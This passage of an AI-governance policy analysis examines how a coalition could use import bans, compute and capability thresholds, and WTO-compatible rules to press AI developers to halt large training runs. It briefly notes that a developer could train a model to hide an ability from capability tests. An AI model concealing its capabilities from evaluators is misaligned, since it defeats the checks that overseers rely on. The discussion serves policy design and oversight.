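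Leicht thinks product rules have more force than this example suggests. He argues that developers can't feasibly build separate AI for each market, so a rule for entering a vital market in effect changes how they develop AI. That is plausible for a duty to run safety tests on a flagship model, but less so for a limit on size or ability, because large developers already sell models of several sizes and can keep the biggest one out of that market.

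### When the exemption stops paying

A small coalition may not have enough customers to make halting worthwhile for an outside developer. Suppose a developer's sales are spread around the world in proportion to GDP. A coalition that had only just met the middle-powers proposal's 20% mark would account for about 20 of the developer's 100 in sales, which is less than halting would cost. Halting would pay only if the coalition made up at least a quarter of the world economy, or more if the developer sold mostly at home.

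The exemption also offers little to developers when businesses run their models for free, as Airbnb and DoorDash do, so it works best as an incentive for companies that sell hosted services.

A developer would also lose more by halting as time passed. At first its models would still be about as good as its rivals', but rivals outside the coalition would keep improving theirs. If the loss started at 25 and rose by 10 a year, it would reach 45 in the third year, and the developer would do better to resume training.

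On the other hand, the first developer to halt would face less competition inside the coalition, because the ban would still shut out its foreign rivals. If it took over 20 of their sales, it would earn 95 by halting, and halting would be profitable as long as it cost less than 60. The extra sales shrink as other developers halt, but so does the cost of halting, because fewer rivals are still training large models.

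Finally, the developer could pretend to halt. If it trained in secret and kept its certificate, it would earn about 100. If inspectors catch it with probability p in a given year, and it then loses that year's sales in the coalition, it earns 100 − 40p on average. That is more than the 75 it would earn by actually halting, unless p is above 62.5%. Inspectors are unlikely to reach that rate against hidden sites with a few hundred chips. The coalition can partly offset this by barring cheats for several years.

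### Products designed to fit under the line

The chip maker Nvidia responded to a threshold much as the example would suggest. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one, set at 600 gigabytes a second, on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached the data speed limit, and its newer H100 ran at 900 gigabytes a second.

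A chip had to exceed both limits to need a licence, so Nvidia only had to get a chip under one of them. Within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, which was essentially an A100 with its connection to other chips slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023. The slower connection makes it harder to train one model on many chips, but engineers can partly work around it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

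In October 2023 the government dropped the limit on connection speed and relied on computing performance, including performance relative to the size of the chip. This stopped sales of the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20, to fit the new limits. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit and it could still do AI, she would control its export the next day.

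A coalition could avoid the first mistake by barring any model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a capability threshold, so that a developer couldn't avoid the ban by lowering only one number. It could also let officials change the limits without a new treaty. But Nvidia kept making the H100 for everyone else, and an AI developer could likewise keep training large models for other markets. A tighter threshold wouldn't stop that training.

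Training just below a line is also not always evasion. If the coalition has set the line where it thinks the danger starts, it should be glad when a developer keeps all its models below that line. It is a problem if the developer keeps only its exported models below it.

### Companies that move

Under an origin test, a developer can also move to a member country. In the example, moving would bring back the 40, so it beats staying if it costs less than 40 a year, and beats halting under the exemption if it costs less than 25. A move on paper might cost far less than 25.

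Manus, an AI agent that browses the web and writes reports for its users, is the best-known recent case. The company behind it had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). In May 2025 it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American investment firm. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off staff and incorporated in Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) explains that these moves let the company avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI companies. In December 2025 Meta bought the company for more than $2 billion.

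The move had satisfied the American rules, but Beijing still treated the technology as Chinese. It blocked Manus's sale to Meta in April 2026, and the two companies had to separate. *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (The Business Times, 2026) reported in June that early backers, including the Chinese company Tencent, planned to buy the company back, and that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China. By August, Manus was becoming independent again and had told some users that it would delete the data they had created since Meta bought it.

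Singapore did not object when China blocked the Meta-Manus deal. Singaporean minister Chee Hong Tat said that a company's home government decides whether the company may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). A coalition member that hoped to attract foreign laboratories might be in the same position.

China has since made leaving harder. New rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July (Lim and Loo, *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, 2026). Companies now have to consider where their staff are and where they developed their technology, as well as where they are incorporated, according to China Money Network's *China’s New Outbound Investment Regulations and Their Impact on Singapore* (2026). Beijing also restricts foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies,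 and in September it extended the restrictions to their spouses and children (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026).

Such controls help the coalition because they make it harder for a laboratory to avoid an origin test by moving. They also harm the coalition because they trap a laboratory that would like to move so that it can halt under inspection, as well as engineers who would like to quit.

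A large company doesn't need to move if it can use a subsidiary elsewhere. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* that OpenAI and Google have confirmed they supply advanced AI to the Singapore units of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. These are sales to Chinese firms rather than imports into a coalition, but a test based only on the place of incorporation would leave the same gap for imports.

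Wildlife traders used a similar gap in CITES, the treaty on trade in endangered species, by sending animals and plants through countries outside the treaty to make illegal trade look legal. De Anzizu (2023), in *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, explains that members responded by accepting an outside country's paperwork only if that country had told the treaty's secretariat which authorities and scientific institutions were responsible. A coalition could similarly refuse certificates from any country that had not named an authority the coalition's inspectors could question.

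### Nordhaus' climate club

An origin ban depends on the foreign government giving in, so the drafter also needs to know when governments respond to trade penalties. Economists have studied this most closely for climate change, where every country benefits when others cut emissions but would prefer not to pay for its own cuts. A halt poses a similar problem, at least for governments that fear superintelligence.

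In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed that a group of countries agree on a minimum price for emitting a ton of carbon dioxide and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. He compared this with a duty on the carbon content of each import, which most advocates of trade penalties preferred. The duty would miss most emissions, though it looks fairer, because it applies only to goods that are traded. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a duty would have almost no effect on its coal-fired power stations. A threshold on imported AI would likewise miss large training runs whose models are not exported to the countries imposing it.

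The uniform tariff is meant to make governments join, so it doesn't need to match the carbon in any particular product. Nordhaus calculated what the United States would gain or lose each year if the other rich countries had already joined and the carbon price were $25 a ton. The last row of the table is calculated from his figures and leaves out what the United States would gain from charging tariffs itself.

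| Billions of dollars a year | Joins | Stays out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |
| 4% tariff, without its own tariff gains | −1.2 | −8.6 | 7.4 |

Most of the incentive to join therefore comes from taxing the countries still outside. A small tariff can make the country that charges it richer, because foreign sellers bear part of the cost. An import ban on AI raises no revenue and deprives members of useful products, so it offers only the weaker incentive in the last row. It also affects only one industry, whereas Nordhaus's tariff covers everything a country exports to the club. A closer equivalent would be a tariff on all goods, including cars and wheat, from states that refuse to halt.

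Nordhaus then tested four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10%, with the world divided into 15 regions. No region joined without a tariff. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, nearly every region joined with a tariff of 2% or 3%. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible benefit. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

The high carbon price fails for the same reason that the exemption fails in the invented example when halting costs more than 40. A stricter rule costs a country much more to follow, but the penalty for staying out is the same. With medium tariffs, a $100 target produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a $50 target, because so few regions joined.

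A halt coalition faces this trade-off when it sets its training limits. A developer gives up far more under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP than under one of 10²⁶, so the lower limit needs a bigger penalty. But the coalition can't simply relax the limit until enough states join. In Nordhaus's model each ton of carbon does the same harm, so a club covering half the world's emissions is still worth having. He notes that the model omits catastrophic thresholds. If one laboratory could build a superintelligence that nobody controls, a halt by most of the others might only delay the disaster.

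*Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) later compared the two approaches in a more detailed model. Border taxes based on carbon content achieved 3.4% of the emission cuts that full cooperation would bring, while a climate club achieved between 33% and 68%, depending on which countries started it.

Two of their reasons for the poor result also apply to AI. Much pollution comes from goods that never cross a border, just as a developer may never export its largest model. The border taxes also depend on the average for a country's whole industry, so a company that cleans up its own factory pays the same as before. Similarly, an origin ban still applies to a laboratory that halts while others in its country continue.

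They also point out that border taxes lower the world price of energy, which leads countries without a carbon tax to burn more. Something similar could happen with computing power. A laboratory that loses its customers in the coalition could switch the chips that served them to training.

Penalties on outsiders have some historical support. De Anzizu credits the trade rules in the Montreal Protocol with helping it become the first environmental treaty that every country ratified. But the protocol also had a fund that paid poorer countries to switch, and giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. A government that thinks it is winning the race to superintelligence would see giving up that race as a much greater sacrifice.

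### Retaliation

Nordhaus assumed that nobody would retaliate, because countries would first change trade law to forbid it. A halt coalition can't assume this. In 2012 the EU postponed a carbon charge on international flights after 26 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, threatened to retaliate.

Hagen and Schneider's *Trade sanctions can harm cooperation on climate protection* allows for retaliation and finds that tariffs help only if the climate club is already large. In a smaller club, the damage from retaliation outweighs the benefit of membership and drives members out. *Boon or Bane?*, the working paper behind this result, concludes that the club then collapses completely. Hagen and Schneider also found that a climate club could not use trade sanctions successfully without both Europe and the United States.

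Farrokhi and Lashkaripour are more optimistic, although they too let outsiders retaliate. In their model, the EU could start a club alone and bring in every other country, but only with a fairly low carbon price. The EU and the United States together could require a price of $53 a ton, and with China they could require $89. The results probably differ partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour have the founders commit themselves first, whereas Hagen and Schneider ask whether members would stay.

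The second question matters more for a coalition of middle powers, since the United States could put pressure on its members one at a time. Washington could raise tariffs, cut off AI chips or order American companies to stop serving a country's banks and hospitals. Leicht expects even the EU's existing AI rules to give way when they become a real burden, because an American developer can ask its government for help.

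Members could agree in advance to compensate whichever of them an outsider punishes first. They could also wait to start the ban until enough states have joined. Hagen and Schneider's result suggests waiting, and so does the example of the invented developer, which has little reason to halt for a small market. But in the meantime, members would keep buying the models they fear and funding the next ones.

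The scope may also affect retaliation. A ban that names American AI gives an American president an obvious reason to retaliate. A rule that admits any developer that halts, whatever its country, is harder to present as an attack on one country, and a certified American laboratory would have a reason to argue against retaliation. But if nearly every leading laboratory is American or Chinese and none has halted, both governments will notice that the rule mainly excludes their companies.

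### States that expect a decisive advantage

Retaliation is a problem for the coalition's members, but a deeper objection is that the states whose behaviour matters most may care least about lost sales. Bourany (2024) calculated that the best design for a climate club includes a 50% tariff on outsiders, more than ten times the rate in Nordhaus' American example. Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran would still stay out, because they earn so much from fossil fuels that joining would cost them more than the tariff. In AI, the United States and China are in that position, and they are also the two countries whose participation in a halt matters most.

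A rough calculation with invented figures shows how large the gap could be. Suppose a ban costs a superpower $100 billion a year in AI sales for five years, or $500 billion in total. If its government thinks racing adds five percentage points to its chance of a decisive advantage over rivals, it should accept the loss if it values that advantage at more than $10 trillion, about a third of America's annual output. A government that expected to dominate the world economy, or feared that a rival would, might value it much more highly.

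Leicht therefore thinks it is hopeless for other countries to try to dictate what the United States does. He argues that the US government considers control over its own AI development strategically essential, and that resisting foreign rules is also an easy way to win votes.

The objection is strong, but it depends on what the government believes. If the government expects superintelligence to escape everyone's control, it gains nothing by winning the race and has a reason to halt even without a ban. Lost sales matter most when a government is unsure. They might also help those in that government who already want to stop, particularly if large companies start complaining about lost customers.

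Companies are also easier to influence than governments. Investors care about revenue, and a laboratory can't pass the benefits of world domination on to its shareholders. A ban that cut a laboratory's income by 40% could slow its next training run, even if its government didn't mind the loss. But the government could replace the lost income, and a superpower that believed AI would give it a decisive advantage probably would.

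Chips may give a coalition more leverage than sales do. A laboratory that loses sales can find other customers or a subsidy, but it can't train a large model without chips. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said a new American rule on chip access "sets everyone back in China". Leicht accepts that countries important to the chip supply chain have real leverage over AI development, though he thinks using it would be economic suicide.

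## Fitting the scope to world trade law

A ban that breaks World Trade Organization (WTO) rules gives other governments a better excuse to retaliate. The United States, China and nearly every likely coalition member belong to the WTO. A coalition treaty wouldn't release its members from their obligations to outsiders, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it.

### The rules a ban would meet

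Two WTO agreements matter most: the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) for goods and the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). A ban could break three kinds of rule:

- **Most-favoured-nation treatment.** A government must treat goods and services from one WTO member at least as well as similar ones from any other country.
- **National treatment.** It must also treat them at least as well as similar domestic ones. For services, this applies only in sectors that the government has listed in its schedule of commitments.
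- **Market access.** In listed service sectors, a government may not limit the number of suppliers unless its schedule says so. In a 2005 case about online gambling, the WTO's Appellate Body, which hears appeals, treated a complete ban as a quota of zero. For goods, the GATT prohibits import bans in general.

Both agreements have general exceptions, including one for measures necessary to protect human life or health. A government that uses an exception must not discriminate arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where the same conditions prevail, or use it as a disguised restriction on trade. This condition is in the opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau. Separate security exceptions give governments more freedom but apply only in a few situations.

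### Good, service or neither

*EU’s AI Regulation and International Economic Law* (Sekine) concludes that AI can be a good or a service. A robot with a model inside is a good, and an online AI tutor is a service. Navigation software is harder to classify because a driver can download it as an app or buy it inside a device.

Trager and colleagues admit in their legal appendix that it is debatable whether trade law covers AI, since no WTO agreement deals with it specifically. They assume it does, because the Appellate Body has applied old commitments to new technology. In 2009, for instance, it held that China's promise to open the distribution of sound recordings included music sent over the internet. Many governments made commitments on computer services in the 1990s, and foreign AI companies would argue that these now cover chatbots.

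Whether a free download of model weights is a good, a service or neither could decide the case. If it is a good, the coalition needs an exception to ban it. If it is a service, most-favoured-nation treatment applies, but the market access and national treatment duties depend on each member's schedule. If giving away a file isn't trade at all, the WTO rules don't apply. No panel has settled this question. It matters less than the status of hosted services, because a government that wins a case may retaliate only in proportion to the trade it has lost. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so China would have lost almost no trade if a ban had stopped them from using the models. But a car or dishwasher that contains a model is clearly a good, so a ban that extends to products has to satisfy the GATT.

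### An origin ban and the security exception

An origin ban would allow a translation app from a coalition member but block the same app from a non-member. This openly breaks most-favoured-nation treatment, so the coalition would probably have to rely on the security exception. That exception lets a government take any action it "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" if the action concerns nuclear materials or military supplies, or is taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

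The first ruling on this exception came from a dispute between Ukraine and Russia. In 2016 Russia made Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan detour through Belarus, and it banned some of them from crossing its territory. Russia argued that no panel could review a government's judgment about its own security, and the United States supported this view. The panel's report, the WTO's *Russia* (2019), rejected the argument but found in Russia's favour after applying four tests:

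1. **There is an emergency.** The panel decides this for itself. Armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, and general instability in or around a state all count, but ordinary political or economic disputes don't.
2. **The government acted during the emergency.**
3. **An essential security interest is at stake.** Examples are protecting the population from external threats and keeping order at home. Governments define these interests themselves, but they must do so in good faith and can't relabel a trade interest as security. The less the emergency resembles war, the more precisely they have to explain the interest.
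4. **The measure plausibly protects that interest.** It fails only if it is too remote from the emergency to be believable.

If a measure passes all four tests, the government alone decides whether it is necessary. Russia passed although it explained very little. It described the emergency as a "hypothetical question" and pointed to a paragraph in one of Ukraine's own trade reports. The panel found this barely sufficient because the UN General Assembly had already recognised an armed conflict.

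A coalition would easily pass the third test if it named its population's survival as the interest. The first test, which requires an emergency in relations between states, would be the hardest. A company training a large model in California does not in itself create such an emergency, and coalition members would have been buying that company's products until the ban began. Sekine doubts that even the EU's AI Act could meet this test in peacetime. The coalition's sanctions might make relations tense enough, and the WTO panel thought it irrelevant who was responsible for an emergency. But a ban imposed before relations became that tense would fail the second test.

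The fourth test is lenient. A ban on an app from a small country with no large data centre does little to keep out dangerous AI, but the coalition could say it wants to press that country's government to join. Its case would be weaker if it said it wanted to protect its own AI companies, because a government may not relabel that kind of trade interest as a security interest.

Later panels have applied the tests more strictly. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia faced an emergency after it cut ties with Qatar, but saw no plausible link between that emergency and its failure to prosecute a broadcaster that was pirating a Qatari company's sports coverage. In 2022 other panels ruled that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was not an emergency that could justify American tariffs. Another 2022 panel ruled against an American requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as Chinese, because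 relations had not come close to breaking down. Sekine notes that this panel also said an emergency need not involve defence or military interests. That would help a coalition worried about civilian laboratories, but the coalition would still have to show that the situation was extremely grave.

The security exceptions also cover action a government takes to meet its obligations under the UN Charter. A binding Security Council resolution on AI would therefore be a much safer basis for a ban, but the United States and China can each veto one.

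### Thresholds that also bind members

A compute or capability threshold doesn't mention countries, so it is easier to defend under trade law than a ban by country of origin. De Anzizu finds that WTO rules allow treaties to restrict trade with non-members. But she advises that the restrictions should mirror the rules between members, or they may count as discriminatory or protectionist. So if the coalition bars foreign models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP from its market, it should also bar its own developers' models above that threshold. Any exemption for older models needs the same cut-off date for foreign and domestic ones. Otherwise, whether some older models are allowed would depend on where they were made.

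A threshold can also discriminate in practice, for instance if nearly all the models above it are American or Chinese. In a 2014 case about seal products, the Appellate Body held that a measure can violate the most-favoured-nation rule through its effects, even if its purpose is legitimate. The government then has to defend that purpose under an exception.

For goods, a capability threshold is probably a little safer than a compute threshold, because it concerns what the product can do, whereas training compute and verified halt status concern how it was made. Trade lawyers traditionally thought that rules about production methods always broke the GATT unless an exception applied. Howse (2002), in *The Appellate Body Rulings in the Shrimp/Turtle Case*, disputes this, arguing that such a rule can be lawful if it treats foreign and domestic producers alike. For services, even a threshold that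 treats foreign and domestic providers alike might break a market-access commitment, because it sets a quota of zero for models above the line.

The coalition would therefore want to be able to use a general exception as well. Sekine considers the word "necessary" the biggest hurdle. The appendix by Trager and colleagues lists what a panel would weigh:

- how important the protected interest is;
- how much the measure contributes to protecting it;
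- how much the measure restricts trade;
- whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available.

They think the dangers of AI clearly satisfy the first point and would justify a severe restriction. The second and fourth depend on the design, but they expect effective trade controls to pass.

That seems too optimistic for a halt coalition. Trager and colleagues defended controls based on internationally agreed standards, and a group without either superpower has a weaker claim that its standards are international. In a 2012 case about tuna labels, the Appellate Body refused to recognise a standard as international because the group behind it admitted new countries only by invitation. The coalition should therefore admit any state that accepts the limits.

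The coalition would also have to show that the ban contributes to safety, which is hard when a compute threshold bars the original GPT-4 but admits the more capable Kimi K2.5. Washington could propose a less restrictive alternative, such as the EU's approach of testing large models while keeping them on sale. The coalition could reply that tests miss hidden abilities and that sales pay for the next training run. But the argument about sales also applies to the developer's small models, so it only weakly supports a threshold.

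### The shrimp–turtle dispute

The WTO's best-known case about other countries' production methods concerned shrimp. Shrimp trawlers can drown sea turtles, so in 1987 the United States required its own trawlers to fit turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the net, or to limit their tow times. Two years later Congress banned imports of shrimp caught in ways that could harm turtles, unless the American government had certified the exporting country.

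Howse explains that the ban became so rigid through American court rulings. At first the State Department applied it only around the Caribbean, where countries had up to three years to comply. Environmental groups sued, and a court ordered the department to apply the ban worldwide from May 1996. The department then tried to admit any shrimp caught with the device, even from uncertified countries, but the court struck that down. On the same day, India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand took the dispute to the WTO.

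A panel ruled that the United States could not make access to its market depend on other countries' conservation policies, because exporters might then face conflicting demands from different markets. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this reasoning in 1998. It held that the US ban on shrimp imports related to conserving an exhaustible natural resource, which the GATT's general exceptions allow. It also found the ban reasonably narrow, since it exempted farmed shrimp and shrimp from waters without turtles, and even-handed in principle, since American trawlers had to protect turtles too.

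The United States lost because of the way it applied the ban. It had negotiated seriously with countries in its own hemisphere but not with the four that complained. *Understanding the WTO*, the organisation's guide, adds that the United States gave technical help, money and longer transition periods only to the countries in its hemisphere. The United States also required exporting countries to adopt a programme essentially identical to its own, and it refused shrimp from uncertified countries even if they were caught with the right device.

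The United States kept the ban but revised how it worked. Malaysia complained again, and in 2001 the Appellate Body accepted the new scheme. The table shows what the United States changed and what a coalition could do in the same position.

| Fault found in 1998 | Revised American scheme | Equivalent in an AI ban |
|---|---|---|
| Serious talks with only some exporting countries | Talks with countries around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia | Comparable offers to every non-member before the ban starts |
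| Countries had to copy the American programme | Programmes only had to be comparable in effectiveness | Other ways of verifying the same training limits |
| No turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries | Admission of individual turtle-safe shipments | Admission of halted developers from non-member states |

Malaysia argued that the United States needed to conclude a treaty before it could ban imports. The WTO's Appellate Body disagreed, because any country in the talks could then have blocked the ban by refusing to sign. The United States only had to negotiate in good faith. A coalition likewise wouldn't have to wait for Washington or Beijing to agree to a halt, but it should be able to show that it tried to negotiate one with them.

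### What the case means for developers who have halted

A developer that has halted in a non-member state is in much the same position as a Thai fisherman who had fitted a turtle excluder device. If the coalition bars the developer because of its country and refuses to look at its evidence, it repeats one of the faults that the WTO's Appellate Body found in the US shrimp ban in 1998. Trager and colleagues propose certifying only whole states, as the Montreal Protocol's exemption does, and a coalition that did so would run this risk.

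The 2001 ruling doesn't settle the matter, though, because the Appellate Body did not adopt the panel's view that the United States had to admit turtle-safe shipments from uncertified countries. Howse concludes that a government may base its ban entirely on the exporting country's policies, provided it takes that country's conditions into account. On this reading, a coalition could limit certification to states if it accepted different ways of enforcing the halt.

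Proving a halt is also much harder than proving the use of a fishing device, because a developer needs inspectors to verify the halt and its government can keep them out. A coalition has a better defence if it refuses a developer for lack of evidence rather than for its nationality, as long as it would also refuse a member country's developer if inspectors couldn't visit it.

The United States defended its measure to protect turtles under the exception for natural resources, which requires only that a measure relate to conservation. The coalition would have to meet a stricter standard, because the exception for human life requires that a measure be necessary.

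### What a ruling could achieve

The Appellate Body that decided the shrimp case has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. Panels still issue reports, but a government that loses can prevent a report from becoming binding by appealing to the empty body. The United States did this with the 2022 rulings on its tariffs and on goods from Hong Kong.

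Some WTO members have agreed to send appeals to arbitrators instead. They include the EU, China, Japan, Canada, Brazil and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. If China challenged another participant's ban, the case could end in a binding decision. If the United States challenged it, that participant could block the ruling by appealing, as the United States has done.

Even a binding ruling can't strike down a law or compensate companies for past losses. If the losing government keeps its ban, the winner may impose trade penalties. After Antigua won the gambling case, arbitrators allowed it only $21 million a year in retaliation, and the United States never fully complied. A large AI exporter could claim far more, but the United States has often raised tariffs in recent years without waiting for the WTO's permission.

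Rulings are also slow. Ukraine began its case in September 2016 and the panel reported in April 2019. The shrimp dispute took five years, and the import ban stayed in force throughout. The models in dispute would probably be obsolete by the time a panel ruled on an AI ban.

Regional trade agreements could create legal problems sooner. The CPTPP, a trans-Pacific agreement whose members include Japan, Canada, Australia and Singapore, forbids discrimination against digital products based on where they were made or who owns them. If Canada joined the coalition and Singapore didn't, an origin ban would break that rule. But the CPTPP's security exception doesn't require an emergency and gives each government more discretion than the WTO's does, so Canada would have a better defence under the CPTPP.

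Middle powers have reasons to follow trade rules even when nobody can enforce them. They rely on the same rules when a larger country threatens them with tariffs, and coalition members might need other countries' support if Washington retaliated. Asking for that support would be harder if their ban shut out every company in those countries.

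## Combining the criteria and testing the rule on sample cases

A drafter can combine several tests in one rule, and the choice between "and" and "or" to join them affects the result about as much as the tests do.

### Joining tests with "and" or "or"

Suppose a compute test misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly bars 5% of harmless ones, while a capability test misses 20% and wrongly bars 10%. These figures are invented, and the table is calculated on the assumption that the two tests' errors are independent.

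| The ban covers a model if it | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models barred |
|---|---|---|
| exceeds the compute line | 30% | 5% |
| exceeds the capability line | 20% | 10% |
| exceeds either line | 6% | 14.5% |
| exceeds both lines | 44% | 0.5% |

If meeting either criterion is enough for a ban, a dangerous model has to get past both tests to escape it, and only 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% do. A rule that bans only models meeting both criteria is easier to evade, because getting past one test is enough. Nvidia kept selling chips to China this way after the first American export limits.

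In practice, the two tests' mistakes overlap. A developer that trains its model to hide an ability can also keep the model small. If every model that the capability test misses is also below the compute line, the "or" rule misses 20%, no better than the capability test alone.

Officials can also run the tests in sequence, with the quicker one first. Suppose 1,000 foreign models are on sale and a thorough capability test takes a team two weeks. Testing all of them would take 2,000 team-weeks, but if a compute check clears 900, testing the other 100 would take only 200. But a dangerous model cleared by the compute check never reaches the testers, so the sequence misses as many dangerous models as a rule that joins the two tests with "and".

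The remedy is to require testing above a low compute threshold. An outright ban would need a much higher threshold to avoid excluding useful products, whereas testing delays a harmless model by only two weeks.

### A layered rule

The rule below uses MIRI's two training limits and assumes the coalition has adopted them at home. The coalition's own developers therefore need inspectors' approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP and may not exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

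1. **Small models are exempt.** Anyone may sell a model trained with less than 10²² FLOP. The count includes the training of any model whose weights it started from.
2. **Larger models from outside start out barred.** A model is from outside if its developer has its head office in a non-member, or if the seller can't show that all the training took place under the coalition's inspectors.
3. **Verified halt status lifts the bar**, but only for models that the developer trained while it held that status.
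4. **A passed capability test also lifts the bar.** The exception is a sale that earns money for a developer that has trained above 10²⁴ FLOP since the halt began and has no verified halt status.
5. **Officials can call in any model for testing** if they have reasonable cause to suspect a dangerous ability. This applies even to exempt models, members' models and models from certified developers. If the model fails, they bar it.

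The exemption has to end well below the halt limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, or developers would gain nothing from verified halt status. If it ended at 10²⁴, all new models from a developer that kept to the halt would be exempt, whether or not the developer accepted inspections. If it ends at 10²², verified status spares the developer a separate test for each model between the two limits. Foreign developers also then need approval from the same threshold as domestic ones, which helps under trade law.

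The low threshold of 10²² FLOP exempts mostly narrow tools. By the usual formula, a model with 7 billion parameters passes it after about 240 billion training tokens, far fewer than the developers of modern chatbots use. Nearly every general chatbot therefore needs a test or a certified developer. Officials couldn't test the 100,000 altered copies of Qwen one by one, but if they test the original with its safeguards removed and after some extra training on dangerous tasks, one result can cover most of the copies. They can require a separate test of any copy that someone seems to have improved further.

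The exception to the test route is meant to maintain the pressure to halt. Without it, a developer could earn more by continuing than by halting, as the hypothetical developer did under the product threshold. The exception does not apply to companies that run free weights, because they pay the laboratory nothing.

### Who has to prove what

Often nobody outside the developer will know how much compute a model was trained with or where it was trained. How the rule works then depends on who has to supply the evidence. The United States has dealt with this problem for several years under its ban on goods made with forced labour in Xinjiang, in western China.

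The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 117-78*, 2021) requires customs officers to presume that anything made wholly or partly in Xinjiang, or by a company on a government list, is a product of forced labour. To get an exception, the importer must follow official guidance, answer every question and show by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labour. Customs must publish the evidence behind any exception within 30 days.

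*New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) explains that guidance from June 2026 separates suspected links from confirmed ones. If customs only suspects a link to Xinjiang, the importer has 30 days to argue that there is no link, so the Act doesn't apply, or to accept the link and try to rebut the presumption. If customs has confirmed the link, it excludes the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest the exclusion or to export or destroy the goods.

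An AI ban needs the same distinction between a seller who claims that the presumption doesn't apply, because the model took less than 10²² FLOP to train, and one who accepts that it applies but claims that the developer has halted. The coalition can ask for less evidence of small size than of a halt, since most small models are harmless.

| Question | Who has to answer it | Evidence needed | Until then |
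|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model below 10²² FLOP? | Seller | Signed declaration, checked at random | Admitted |
| Did all training take place under inspection? | Seller | Data-centre and inspection records | Barred |
| Has the developer halted? | Developer | Inspectors' finding | Barred |
| Has an uncertified developer gone above 10²⁴ FLOP since the halt began? | Officials | Reasonable cause, such as its own announcements or chip purchases | Test route open |
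| Is an exempt model dangerous? | Officials | Reasonable cause to test it, then the result | Admitted |

### What the Uyghur Act's record suggests

Troutman's *High-Voltage Enforcement* (2026) reports that customs stopped about 7,325 shipments in the 2025 fiscal year and eventually released only about 6.5% of them, or fewer than 500. Some of the released shipments had no link to Xinjiang, so importers must have rebutted the presumption in even fewer cases.

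McAllister and colleagues report that customs detained 17,651 shipments and refused 10,959 between the start of fiscal 2025 and April 2026. These figures are hard to reconcile with Troutman's count of just over 18,000 since 2022. In January 2026 customs began measuring individual import transactions in its public statistics, which may explain part of the gap. Even on the later figures, customs refused 62% of the shipments it detained.

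Part of the reason is that evidence from Xinjiang is hard to get. Allen & Overy's *Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Increases Pressure on U.S. Businesses* (2022) warned that restrictions on independent audits there could turn the presumption into a complete ban. A developer whose government refuses to admit inspectors would have the same difficulty proving a halt. This is a good reason to keep the capability test as a second way to gain entry, because testers can examine downloaded weights without that government's permission.

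A presumption also makes the decision to apply it matter a great deal. The government task force that keeps the list added Camel Group, a Chinese battery maker, in August 2023. The evidence included a 2017 social media post in which a county government named Camel among the companies receiving transferred workers. Camel asked to come off the list in November 2023, and the government refused in July 2024. In *Camel Group Co., Ltd. v. United States of America*, Wang (2026), a trade-court judge, sent the case back for another decision in August 2026 and left Camel on the list in the meantime. The government needs only reasonable cause to list a company, but Wang held that the company needs clear and convincing evidence to get off, meaning that its claim must be highly probable.

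A model would be obsolete after three years of such delay, so a coalition needs deadlines and a rule for what happens when officials miss them. According to Mondaq's *CBP Faces Legal Challenge Over Exclusion of Camel Energy's Battery Imports*, Camel's American affiliate complains that customs never made a formal decision on its shipments, so its protests failed by default after months of waiting. The coalition could give a hosted service a provisional licence if its model is below 10²⁴ FLOP and testers haven't finished within 60 days. It could keep out larger models and all downloadable weights until testing is finished.

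Under the Act, every shipment needs its own proof, and no company can earn a general exception. AI is easier to handle in this respect because copies of a model file are identical, so one decision can cover all of them, and officials can check a copy by its hash. But physical goods carry more evidence of their origin. *Assessing the Impact of the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank, describes three laboratories that customs opened to identify the origin of materials from their isotopes. Model weights carry no comparable trace, so the coalition would have to punish false records heavily.

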